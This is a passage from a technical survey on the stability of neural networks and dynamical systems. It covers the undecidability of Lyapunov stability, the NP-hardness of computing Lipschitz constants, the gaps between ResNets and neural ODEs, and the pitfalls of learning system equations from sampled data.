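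Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proves the conjecture. The acknowledgement says that the results came from ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and that the author takes no intellectual credit for them. The main theorem has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The argument turns a computer program into an equation whose stability depends on whether the program halts:

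1. Run the program with a limit of one step, then restart it with a limit of two steps, and so on. If it halts after $T$ steps, the restarts stop once the limit reaches $T$. Otherwise they go on forever.
2. Build a differential equation that imitates this procedure. A built-in clock alternates between computing the next memory state and copying it back.
3. Add a coordinate so that each restart pushes the state farther from zero, by a roughly constant factor.

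If the program halts, no trajectory can grow by more than some fixed factor, so zero is Lyapunov stable. If it never halts, one trajectory grows without limit. The equation is homogeneous, so scaling a trajectory gives another trajectory that runs at a different speed. Scaled-down copies of the growing trajectory can therefore start arbitrarily close to zero and still reach a distance of 1 from it, which makes zero unstable.

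The first half of this argument holds even for starting states that encode nothing meaningful, because each restart erases everything except the step limit. If the program halts, such a state therefore triggers only a bounded number of restarts. Supplementary results in the same work reduce the number of variables needed to five. The question remains open for three and four variables.

Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, soon proved a similar theorem for global asymptotic stability. It holds for every odd degree from 3 upwards, given enough variables, and also has a Lean formalisation. The other degrees are easier because degree 1 is linear and homogeneous systems of even degree are never asymptotically stable. For example, solutions of $\dot x = x^2$ that start above zero move away from it.

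For the homogeneous systems in this theorem, a program can still confirm every stable case. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Bachir El Khadir proved that each stable system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials of a particular form. For each degree, an algorithm due to Alfred Tarski decides whether such a function exists, so a program can try one degree after another and halt when it finds one. On an unstable system the search runs forever, and an observer can never rule out that the next degree will succeed. No program can halt on exactly the unstable systems, because running it alongside this search would decide stability in every case.

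### A stable system with no polynomial certificate

Ahmadi had conjectured that every stable homogeneous system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a counterexample with two variables and degree 3. In polar coordinates it is

$$\dot r = r^3(-1 + 5\cos 2\theta), \qquad \dot\theta = r^2.$$

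Dividing the equations gives $d(\log r)/d\theta = -1 + 5\cos 2\theta$. The cosine averages to zero over a full turn, so each turn multiplies the distance from zero by $e^{-2\pi}$, or about 1/535. Within a turn, though, the state can first move out to about 34 times its starting distance. The factor $e^{-5\sin 2\theta}$ in the function $V = r^2e^{-5\sin 2\theta}$ cancels this oscillation, so $\dot V = -2r^2V$, which proves global asymptotic stability.

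No polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for this system. On the unit circle, the logarithm of a positive homogeneous polynomial can vary only by a limited amount at the frequency of the swing. Liu and Fitzsimmons show that a polynomial Lyapunov function would require $5/2 < 2$, which is false. A ratio of polynomials does work, in line with Ahmadi and El Khadir's theorem.

They also show that no real-analytic $V$ (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) works, even close to the equilibrium. A network of $\tanh$ units is real-analytic, so no such network, however large, can be a strict Lyapunov function for this system around zero. A failed search for a learned certificate is therefore not a reliable sign of instability, although Mehrjou and Schölkopf had loosely suggested it was, reasoning that neural networks can approximate any function. A close approximation to a valid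 $V$ can still violate the inequalities near the equilibrium.

An algorithm can decide a weaker version of the stability question for a wide range of systems, as long as the states and the running time are bounded. In *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018) let the program answer either "stable" or "unstable under some numerical error of size at most $\delta$", and it may give either answer when both are true. Over unlimited time, even this version is undecidable. Engineers can usually accept the error tolerance, but the time limit means that the answer doesn't cover what happens later.

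### Why exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network without a loop is computable in principle, because the network consists of finitely many linear pieces and the constant is the largest stretch factor of any piece. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the network's size. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of minimising a quadratic function on a hypercube.

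A network built from a graph shows the difficulty more directly. Choose a direction for each edge of the graph, and give the network one input per edge and one ReLU unit per vertex. The weight vector $m_i$ of vertex $i$ has a 1 for each edge that leaves $i$, a −1 for each edge that enters it, and zeros elsewhere. The output is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i \cdot x).$$

On each linear piece, some set $S$ of units is active, and the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors. An edge with both ends in $S$ contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ to this sum, an edge with one end in $S$ contributes 1 or −1, and an edge with neither end in $S$ contributes 0. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges that connect $S$ to the rest of the graph.

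The longest possible sum is the gradient at the input $x$ equal to that sum. Removing a unit in $S$ with $m_i \cdot x \le 0$ would make the sum longer, and so would adding a unit outside $S$ with $m_i \cdot x \ge 0$. Since the sum is already the longest, no such units exist, and exactly the units in $S$ are active at $x$. The squared Lipschitz constant of $f$ is therefore the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups. Finding this number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. For a triangle, the best cut has two edges, so the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, while the product of the layer norms is 3.

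Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor much smaller than $d$ for networks with $d$ inputs and two common non-Euclidean norms. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that, for three-layer networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP. If a ReLU is added after a two-layer network without biases, the new network's Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original output is never positive. Deciding whether the original output is ever positive is NP-hard, and an estimate within any fixed factor would reveal whether the constant is zero.

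Networks with few inputs are easier. For networks like $f$, with positive output weights, known exact algorithms take on the order of $n^{d-1}$ steps for $n$ units and $d$ inputs. With 100 units, that is about 100 steps for two inputs but $10^{18}$ for ten. The 2025 paper shows that for general two-layer networks the exponent must grow with $d$, again under a standard assumption. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that requiring positive output weights does not remove the difficulty.

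A certified radius needs only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Computing the constant exactly is hard in the worst case, but a good bound may still be possible for a particular network. *ExLipBaB* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact constant of a piecewise linear network if it runs to the end. If stopped early, the algorithm returns valid upper and lower bounds, and the gap between them limits how loose the certificate can be.

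## Why a trained network rarely matches one differential equation

A stability proof applies to a running system only if its equations match that system. A proof about a network's own update rule does this automatically. Many proofs instead model the network with a differential equation, and their conclusions carry over only if the two behave alike. For a recurrent network, this depends mainly on whether one update is a small enough step. For a ResNet, the equation must also account for weights that change from layer to layer.

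### Steps that are too large

As the first section showed, $\dot x = -x + \tanh(-2x)$ settles at zero, but the RNN unit with the same weight alternates between two values. The difference comes from the step size. Near zero, $\tanh(-2x) \approx -2x$, so an Euler step of size $h$ multiplies a small state by $1 - 3h$. The state shrinks only if $h < 2/3$. The RNN update is an Euler step with $h = 1$, which multiplies a small state by −2.

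Rotation lowers the limit further. In the earlier pair of neurons that excite and inhibit each other with strength $a$, the weight matrix has eigenvalues $\pm ia$, so an Euler step near zero has eigenvalues $1 - h \pm iha$. Their size is below 1 when $(1-h)^2 + h^2a^2 < 1$, which simplifies to

$$h < \frac{2}{1 + a^2}.$$

The step would have to be below about 0.615 at $a = 1.5$ and below 0.12 at $a = 4$. At $a = 1.5$, the continuous-time LMI proves that the differential equation contracts at a rate of 0.25 under every input. But the RNN with the same weights moves away from zero and, from almost every start, ends up cycling through four states whose entries are all ±0.86. The discrete-time LMI rejects both sets of weights, so it is the right test for an RNN.

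### The gap between a ResNet and its neural ODE

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, write a ResNet with $N$ layers as

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac1N f(x_n, \theta_n),$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights of layer $n$. For one fixed network, the factor $1/N$ is only notation, because $f$ can absorb it. It matters when one compares networks of increasing depth. A matching neural ODE is $\dot x(s) = \varphi(x(s), s)$ for $0 \le s \le 1$, where $\varphi$ equals $f(\cdot, \theta_n)$ at $s = n/N$ and changes smoothly in between. The distance between the two is at most

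$$\Big\|x_n - x\big(\tfrac nN\big)\Big\| \le \frac{e^L - 1}{L}\cdot\frac{C_N}{2N}, \qquad C_N = \max \big\|\partial_s\varphi + (\partial_x\varphi)\,\varphi\big\|.$$

By the chain rule, the expression inside $C_N$ is the acceleration $\ddot x$. An Euler step follows a straight line, so it misses the curved solution by at most $C_N/(2N^2)$, and the errors from $N$ steps add up to at most $C_N/(2N)$. The first factor accounts for later layers amplifying earlier errors. It depends on $L$, the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ with respect to the state, and is about 1.7 for $L = 1$ and 2,200 for $L = 10$.

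The bound goes to zero as the depth $N$ grows only if $C_N$ grows more slowly than $N$. The term $\partial_s\varphi$ measures how fast the layers change with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, $\varphi$ must change by that amount over a distance of $1/N$. Then $\partial_s\varphi$ grows like $N$ and cancels the $1/N$ in the bound.

Sander and colleagues give an example where the gap persists. The weights alternate between 1 and −1, and the correction is $f = \theta^2$. Each of the $N$ layers adds $1/N$, so a network that starts at 0 outputs 1. If the neural ODE interpolates the weights linearly, the weight passes through zero between each pair of layers, and its square averages 1/3. The ODE therefore ends at 1/3, and the gap is 2/3 at any depth.

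Interpolating the corrections instead of the weights removes this gap, because it gives the ODE $\dot x = 1$, which matches the network exactly. The same method leaves a gap in another of the paper's examples, where the correction of layer $n$ is the number $n$. Starting from 0, the network ends at $(N-1)/2$ and the ODE at $N/2$, so the gap is 1/2 for every $N$. A ResNet therefore does not determine a unique neural ODE, and anyone who uses a neural ODE has to choose which one and then check the gap.

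### Trajectories that cross

If the right-hand side of a differential equation is Lipschitz in the state, two different solutions can never be in the same state at the same time. In one dimension, they therefore keep their order, so no flow can send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1. A single ResNet layer with the correction $-2x$ can swap the two because it adds the correction in one discrete step.

Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer ResNets to compute $x^2/2$ and $-x^2/2$. The trajectories were smooth and did not cross for $x^2/2$, which preserves the order of positive inputs, but they crossed for $-x^2/2$, which reverses it. A layer can reverse the order of two states only if $f$ differs between them by more than $N$ times their distance, where $N$ is the number of layers. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$ is therefore above 300 in the second network, and the factor $e^L$ makes the bound useless.

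Extra variables can get around the restriction. In *DeepNets*, Kuntz gives the example of $x \mapsto x^2$, which no one-dimensional flow can compute because the trajectories starting at $x$ and $-x$ would have to meet. With a second variable $z$ that starts at zero, the equations $\dot x = 0$, $\dot z = x^2$ give $z(1) = x^2$. Kuntz reports that a neural ODE can represent any continuous function exactly if its state has at least as many dimensions as the input and output combined. This means a suitable ODE exists, but its path need not resemble the states inside a given ResNet.

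A neural ODE can also run backwards, which would save memory in training. Backpropagation needs the state at every layer. For a 152-layer ResNet and a batch of 128 images, storing these states takes about 22 GiB, roughly 100 times as much as the weights. Sander and colleagues tried to recover the states from the output instead, using

$$\tilde x_n = \tilde x_{n+1} - \frac1N f(\tilde x_{n+1}, \theta_n).$$

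The formula for recovering a layer's input subtracts the correction evaluated at the layer's output, when it should use the correction at the input. If one layer halves the state, the formula recovers only 75% of the original, compared with 98% if 23 layers halve it together, each shrinking it by the same factor.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, training failed when they used the formula in one 23-block stage of a 101-layer ResNet. The formula worked in a much deeper network with 100 blocks per stage. To prepare this network, they trained one whose blocks shared the same weights within each stage, copied those weights into the deeper network, and then let the weights differ. Fine-tuning with recovered states raised the deeper network's accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary 101-layer ResNet.

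The failure shows that the corrections in an ordinary ResNet can be too large for recovery. The success is weaker evidence for a neural ODE than it seems, because the error bound for recovery requires small corrections but not similar neighbouring layers.

### When training keeps neighbouring layers similar

The simplest way to make layers similar is to give them all the same weights, which makes the term $\partial_s\varphi$ zero. The remaining question is whether training leads the network and the neural ODE to the same weights. In *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights*, Avelin and Nyström (2019) proved that the expected weights and losses of the two differ by at most a constant times $1/N$ over a fixed training time. The proof models stochastic gradient descent as a continuous random process and limits how large the weights in the loss can become.

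Even when layers can have different weights, gradient descent can keep the weights of neighbouring layers close. Neighbouring layers receive almost the same state and error signal, so their gradients are almost the same. For linear layers, Sander and colleagues proved that if neighbouring weights start within about $1/N$ of each other, and the weights and the initial error are small enough, neighbouring weights stay that close throughout training. The network then approaches a neural ODE at the rate $1/N$.

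*Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to nonlinear networks. The theorem requires a smooth, bounded activation, the factor $1/N$, and starting weights that vary smoothly across layers. It also assumes that gradients are clipped and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. It holds for any fixed training time, but the bound on the difference between neighbouring layers grows exponentially with that time. In the paper's experiments, this difference grew much more slowly. Extending the theorem to unlimited training time also requires small target values and a width proportional to the number of training examples.

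Most networks start from independent random weights, and many use ReLU, so they fall outside these assumptions. Marion and colleagues trained convolutional ResNets on CIFAR-10 to see what happens when the assumptions fail, and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly from layer to layer.

| Activation | Starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
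|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (a smooth version of ReLU) | Same in every layer | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

The two GELU rows are the cleanest comparison because only their starting weights differ. The smooth network was 5.8 points less accurate on test images and also fitted the training images less well. A designer can therefore obtain a network close to a neural ODE, but doing so lowered accuracy in this experiment.

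### How trained weights vary with depth

In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained ResNets of many depths and measured how their weights changed. They found three patterns, none of which matched the usual neural ODE.

Fully connected $\tanh$ networks came closest. On synthetic data, with up to 10,321 layers, the trained factor in front of each correction shrank like $N^{-0.7}$ and the weights inside it like $N^{-0.3}$. After rescaling, the weights varied smoothly with depth. But $\tanh z \approx z$ for small $z$, so

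$$N^{-0.7}\tanh\big(N^{-0.3}\bar A\,x\big) \approx \frac1N\,\bar A\,x.$$

With the biases included, the limit is the linear equation $\dot x = \bar A(s)\,x + \bar b(s)$, which no longer contains the activation function. A stability analysis of the usual neural ODE, which has saturating units, would therefore describe the wrong system.

In fully connected ReLU networks, the weights jumped from layer to layer, and their running sum looked like a random walk around a smooth trend. When Cohen and colleagues removed the rough part and kept the trend, the ReLU network's training loss rose about tenfold, so the jumps had helped the network fit the training data. The same change barely affected the $\tanh$ network.

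The convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had between 8 and 121 residual connections, compared with 50 in a standard 152-layer ResNet. As depth increased, the largest weights did not shrink, and the sum of the squared weights over all layers stayed about the same. Cohen and colleagues infer that a few layers make large changes while most make small ones. If this pattern continues at greater depths, the state always jumps at those few layers, and no continuous equation describes it in the limit. The evidence covers only a 15-fold range of depths and is based on the overall size of the weights. A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), also found that the limit may be an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither.

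### Random layers that average out

A network with rough weights can still follow a neural ODE, although Marion and colleagues took rough weights as a sign that it does not. In the example with weights 1 and −1, the weights never become smooth, but the equation $\dot x = 1$ still describes the network exactly because it averages the layers' corrections.

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that the same thing happens with independent random starting weights. Suppose each of $N$ layers has $M$ units, and each unit contributes a correction $\phi(x, z)$ that depends on its weights $z$, scaled by $1/(NM)$. As the depth grows, the trained network approaches

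$$\dot x(s) = \mathbb E\big[\phi(x(s), Z(s))\big],$$

where $Z(s)$ is a random draw from the weights at depth $s$. Chizat calls this a Neural Mean ODE. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the error is of order

$$\frac1N + \frac1{\sqrt{NM}}.$$

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method. The second comes from replacing an average by a finite sample of $NM$ units. It vanishes as depth increases, even if each layer has only one unit.

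Chizat checked the formula on a small task with ten training examples and ten state variables. After 100 gradient steps, the measured errors were close to $0.15/N + 0.22/\sqrt{NM}$, with both coefficients fitted by hand. For $N = 100$ layers of $M = 1$ unit each, the fitted formula gives an error of 0.0015 from the step size and 0.022 from sampling. Cutting the sampling error to a tenth would take 100 times as many units.

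The size of the corrections determines whether their randomness fades with depth. Adding up $N$ independent random terms of size $1/N$ leaves a random part of about $1/\sqrt N$, which shrinks as depth grows. With terms of size $1/\sqrt N$, the random part stays at about 1. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) showed that in this second case, a network with independent starting weights approaches a stochastic differential equation, in which noise acts at every depth. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) analyses transformers in this regime. For linear residual networks, *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that the approximation still holds after any fixed number of gradient steps, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. A stochastic equation describes the whole family of networks that different random draws would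 produce, so a stability proof for one trained network would have to account for the particular noise in that network.

The output can be closer to the limit than the states inside the network are. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, compare the two errors for a state with $D$ variables:

$$\text{states: } \frac1N + \sqrt{\frac{D}{NM}}, \qquad \text{outputs: } \frac1N + \frac1{\sqrt{NM}} + \frac{D}{NM}.$$

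With $D = M = 1{,}024$ and $N = 32$, and leaving out unknown constants, the error is 0.21 for the state and 0.07 for the output. The output error is smaller because the output depends on only a few directions of the state, so errors in the other directions hardly affect it. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) also reports this faster convergence in experiments. However, a Lyapunov function depends on the state, so a Lyapunov proof carries over to the network only if the larger state error is small.

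All these theorems contain unstated constants that may be large. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) states that a naive extension of one earlier proof would give a bound that grows triply exponentially with the number of training steps. It studies the optimiser AdamW because transformers usually fail to train with plain stochastic gradient descent without careful tuning. Gibson and Reisinger's theorem needs an activation with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. A limit theorem concerns a sequence of ever deeper networks, so it does not by itself give the size of the gap between a particular 50-layer network and the differential equation.

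### Neural ODEs that depend on their solver

A neural ODE can have these problems too, even though its designers start from a differential equation. A computer has to solve the equation in steps, and training fits the weights to the result of those steps, which can differ from the exact solution. Suppose the task is to reverse the sign of a number $x$, and the solver takes one Euler step with $h = 1$. The equation $\dot x = -2x$ then gives the correct answer, $x - 2x = -x$. A more accurate solver fails with the same equation, since two half-steps give 0 and the exact solution at $t = 1$ is about $0.14x$, which has the wrong sign.

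In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODE classifiers with different step sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two synthetic datasets, then tested them with other solvers. Models trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more accurate solver. On one synthetic task, trajectories crossed at a step size of 1/8 but did not cross at 1/256. For models trained below a critical step size, which differed between datasets, switching to an equally or more accurate solver made no clear difference.

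With the solver used in training, accuracy did not clearly depend on step size, so good test results don't show whether the network matches a differential equation. Ott and colleagues suggest checking this during training. Their algorithm periodically compares the accuracy on one batch with that of a finer solver, and shortens the steps if the finer solver does much worse. Because the check measures only accuracy, it can miss changes in the trajectories that don't affect the predicted classes.

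Even a model that passes can have the wrong stability properties. In one of the synthetic tasks, a particle with friction rolls into one of three valleys, and its class is the valley where it stops. The true equation has a stable equilibrium for each class. The trained neural ODE had none of these equilibria and classified the starting points by pushing the three classes into different regions.

### Parts of a network that do not fit an equation

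In a neural ODE, the state has a fixed number of variables and changes continuously, at a finite rate that depends only on the state, the time and a known input. Many ordinary network components violate at least one of these conditions.

Image networks usually reduce the resolution and add channels from layer to layer, so the number of variables changes. Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest using separate ODE blocks, connected by ordinary layers that raise or lower the dimension. A stability proof for one block then doesn't cover the next, and a proof for the whole network must also bound how much each connecting layer stretches distances. Each block also has fewer layers to approximate its equation.

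Pooling merges states that the flow of a differential equation would keep distinct. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, turns both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ into 1. The original ResNet has a similar problem because, as Avelin and Nyström point out, it applies ReLU after adding the correction to the state. If the correction is zero, states of −1 and −2 both become 0. ResNet's inventors removed this outer ReLU in their next version, and most of the theory assumes that later form.

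Normalisation layers rescale the state. During training, batch normalisation uses the average and spread of the whole batch, so the update for one image depends on the other images. After training, it uses fixed values and becomes a linear map, so the equation differs between training and use. Layer normalisation uses the average and spread of a single state, and it can be extremely steep. For a state with two entries, it gives $(1, -1)$ if the first is larger and $(-1, 1)$ if the second is, however small the difference. Software adds a small constant to the divisor, which makes the slope finite but still very large.

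Solutions of the differential equation remain unique when the activation is ReLU, because ReLU is Lipschitz despite its corner. But the linearisation test fails if an equilibrium lies at the corner. The neuron $\dot x = -x + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ has an equilibrium at zero, where the slope is 1 above and −1 below, so it has no Jacobian there. Corners also affect training. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) proves that the gradients of a deep network with shared weights approach those of its neural ODE if the activation is smooth enough. Marion and colleagues prove in a simple setting that training with ReLU destroys smoothness across layers.

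The gates of an LSTM can change its memory too much in one step for a differential equation to match. If a gate keeps 90% of the memory and nothing new comes in, the update is an Euler step for $\dot x = -0.1x$, whose exact solution keeps 90.5% over the same step. If the gate keeps 1%, the corresponding equation is $\dot x = -0.99x$, and its exact solution keeps 37%. The differential equation can therefore be much less accurate at steps where the same network discards most of its memory.

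Inputs to recurrent networks also arrive one at a time, as words or video frames, while a differential equation needs an input at every moment, so the modeller has to choose the values in between. If the input alternates between 1 and −1 and a unit responds to its square, linear interpolation causes the same error as in the example by Sander and colleagues, where the equation gives a third of the correct total. Holding each input constant until the next arrives avoids this error, but then the input jumps, and the stability proof has to cover sudden switches like those that made the two-neuron network with $a = 4$ diverge from its neighbours.

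## Learning a system's equations from incomplete data

A neural network can also model another system. Scientists record how a pendulum, an ecosystem or the atmosphere changes, train a network to predict the next measurement, and then let the network run on its own. A stability result for the network applies to the real system only if training has recovered the dynamics that produced the data. Training can fail to do this even when the data contain no noise, because measurements come at discrete times, usually leave out some variables, and cover only part of the state space. They also constrain the values of the learned function much more tightly than its slopes.

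### Samples at discrete times

Measurements taken every $\Delta t$ do not determine what happens in between. The oscillations $\cos t$ and $\cos\big((1 + 2\pi/\Delta t)\,t\big)$ agree at every sample, so no amount of data at those times can distinguish them.

Training with a numerical solver adds an error of its own. Suppose the real system is $\dot x = \lambda x$, so that exact samples satisfy $x_{k+1} = e^{\lambda\Delta t}x_k$. The model is $\dot x = wx$, and training takes one solver step per sample. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, show that with a solver of order $p$ the model fits the data perfectly when

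$$\sum_{i=0}^{p} \frac{(w\Delta t)^i}{i!} = e^{\lambda\Delta t}.$$

The left side is a truncated version of $e^{w\Delta t}$, so the solution is not $w = \lambda$. For Euler's method, $p = 1$ and $w = (e^{\lambda\Delta t} - 1)/\Delta t$.

Training with Euler steps can change the stability of the learned system. The frictionless oscillator $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -x$ has eigenvalues $\pm i$, but a linear model trained on its data with Euler steps of $\Delta t = 0.1$ learns eigenvalues of about $-0.050 \pm 0.998i$. The model's Euler steps match the data exactly at that step size, but solutions of the learned differential equation lose about 5% of their amplitude per unit of time and spiral to rest. The learned system is therefore asymptotically stable, while the real one is only Lyapunov stable.

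Krishnapriyan and colleagues detect such models with a convergence test from numerical analysis. They train the model at the data's spacing $\Delta t$, run it with many other step sizes $h$, and plot the error against $h$. If the model approximates some differential equation, the error should level off near its value at $h = \Delta t$ as $h$ shrinks. Euler-trained networks failed on the oscillator and on four harder systems, including a pendulum and a two-species population model. Their error was low at $h = \Delta t$ but rose sharply at smaller and larger step sizes. Networks with the same architecture passed when a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, RK4, replaced Euler's method. For the oscillator, the formula gives an error in RK4's learned eigenvalues of less than one part in a million.

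Passing the test had practical value. For a simulated fluid flow recorded every 0.5 time units, the RK4-trained network also produced accurate images for times between the recordings. For the pendulum, it followed trajectories from new starting angles using time steps 100 times finer than those in the training data, while the Euler-trained network soon diverged from them.

Even with a higher-order solver, a wrong model can fit the data. With $p = 2$, $\lambda = -1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, the equation for $w$ has two solutions, about −1.002 and −19.0. Both reproduce every sample, but only the first is close to $\lambda$. The convergence test would reject the second, because with small steps that model decays 19 times too fast.

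Unlike the accuracy check by Ott and colleagues, the convergence test compares whole trajectories. An exact model of the faster oscillation above would pass, so passing does not show that a model matches the true equation. Krishnapriyan and colleagues restrict the test to non-chaotic systems, because even a correct model of a chaotic system soon departs from the recorded trajectory.

The problem also affects methods other than neural networks. SINDy, a widely used method, writes $\dot x$ as a sum of a few terms from a library chosen in advance, such as $x$, $xy$ and $x^3$. It usually estimates $\dot x$ from differences between samples. It failed the convergence test in the same way when it used the simplest difference formula, but passed with a fourth-order formula.

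Networks that predict the next sample without solving a differential equation have other faults. *Pathologies of Neural Networks As Models of Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2021) reports that they can map two different states to the same next state, which the flow of a differential equation never does. They can also show the wrong bifurcations, the points where a small change in a parameter alters the long-run behaviour. One remedy is to train the network on data with varying time steps and then differentiate its output with respect to the time step. In several test cases, the resulting derivative converged to the true equations.

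### Variables that nobody measured

If only the position $x$ of the oscillator is recorded, no equation $\dot x = f(x)$ can describe the data. The oscillator passes through $x = 0$ once on its way up and once on its way down, so the same value has two different derivatives. Past measurements can replace the missing velocity, because the samples satisfy

$$x_{k+1} = 2\cos(\Delta t)\,x_k - x_{k-1}.$$

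A recurrent network can keep the earlier value in its state, which is one reason to prefer it to a network that receives only the latest measurement.

Past values of the recorded variable help only if the missing variable affects it. In the system $\dot x = -x$, $\dot z = z$, $x$ decays to zero while $z$ grows without limit, and no method can infer that growth from a record of $x$, however long.

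### States that the data never visit

The system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ diverges from any starting point with $|x| > 1$. If all recorded states lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the model $\dot x = -x$ differs from the true derivative by at most 0.027 on that range. But the model is globally stable, so it predicts a return to zero even from states where the real system diverges.

Long recordings do not necessarily solve this, because a system that has settled on its attractor stays there. Take

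$$\dot x = y + c\,x(1 - x^2 - y^2), \qquad \dot y = -x + c\,y(1 - x^2 - y^2).$$

On the unit circle, the terms with $c$ vanish and the state moves around the circle at constant speed. Off the circle, the distance $r$ from the origin obeys $\dot r = c\,r(1 - r^2)$. The circle attracts nearby states if $c = 1$ and repels them if $c = -1$, in which case a trajectory that starts at $r = 1.01$ diverges. Both models fit data from the circle perfectly, but during a rollout small errors soon push the state off the circle, and the model with $c = -1$ then diverges.

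Balogh, Saint-Martin and Ribes, in *A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems*, found instability of this kind in a model of the atmosphere. Developers of climate models use neural networks to represent processes too small to simulate, and the combined models often become unstable. Earlier attempts to recreate this problem in a toy system had failed, because networks trained on one orbit of the three-variable Lorenz equations reproduce those equations well. Balogh and colleagues added variables to the Lorenz system. A few were enough for networks trained on a single orbit to give unstable runs, and adding more made such runs more frequent.

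Training on states chosen by Latin hypercube sampling fixed the instability. This method divides the range of each variable into equal slices and places one sample in every slice, so the training states spread over a whole box instead of a thin attractor. It requires evaluating the true equations at chosen states, which is easy in a simulation but impossible with only a historical record.

### Slopes that a close fit leaves free

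Two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different slopes. If a model learns

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$$

instead of $f(x)$, its values are off by at most $\varepsilon$, but its slope can be off by $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 0.01 and 100. Stability depends on the slopes, because they make up the Jacobian.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a neural ODE on 10,000 states of the ordinary Lorenz system. Its average relative error in the derivative $\dot x$ was below 5% on test states, but in a long run it produced a trajectory unlike almost any real one. The model's largest Lyapunov exponent was close to the true 0.9, but its most negative one was far from the true −14.5. That exponent describes contraction across the attractor,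 which is so thin in this direction that the data contain little information about how $\dot x$ changes along it.

They then added a second term to the training loss, which penalises the difference between the model's Jacobian and the true one. The table compares three architectures. The distance it reports is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn the model's long-run distribution of states into the real one.

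| Architecture | Training loss | Distance between distributions | Error in Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Values only | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | Values and Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.012 |
| ResNet | Values only | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| ResNet | Values and Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values only | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values and Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.051 |

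The ResNet trained on values alone roughly matched the correct distribution, but its Lyapunov exponents were badly wrong, so an attractor that looks right does not show that the stability properties are right. Adding training states off the attractor did not correct the statistics, unlike in the work of Balogh and colleagues, whose networks failed by becoming unstable.

Park and colleagues explain the improvement with shadowing. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model matches both the values and the Jacobian closely, each of its trajectories stays near some real trajectory for all time. The Lorenz system is outside that class, so the support there is experimental. The method also needs the true Jacobian, which can come from a simulator but not from ordinary measurements.

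### How one-step errors accumulate

Let $P$ be the real system's map from one step to the next, and $f$ the learned one. Starting from the same state, the real trajectory is $u_{n+1} = P(u_n)$ and the rollout is $\hat u_{n+1} = f(\hat u_n)$. The rollout error is $e_n = \hat u_n - u_n$, with $e_0 = 0$. Adding and subtracting $f(u_n)$ gives

$$e_{n+1} = \big[f(u_n + e_n) - f(u_n)\big] + \big[f(u_n) - P(u_n)\big].$$

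The second bracket is $d_n$, the error the model makes in one step from a correct state. If $e_n$ is small, the first bracket is approximately the learned Jacobian $J$ at $u_n$ times $e_n$, so

$$e_{n+1} \approx J e_n + d_n.$$

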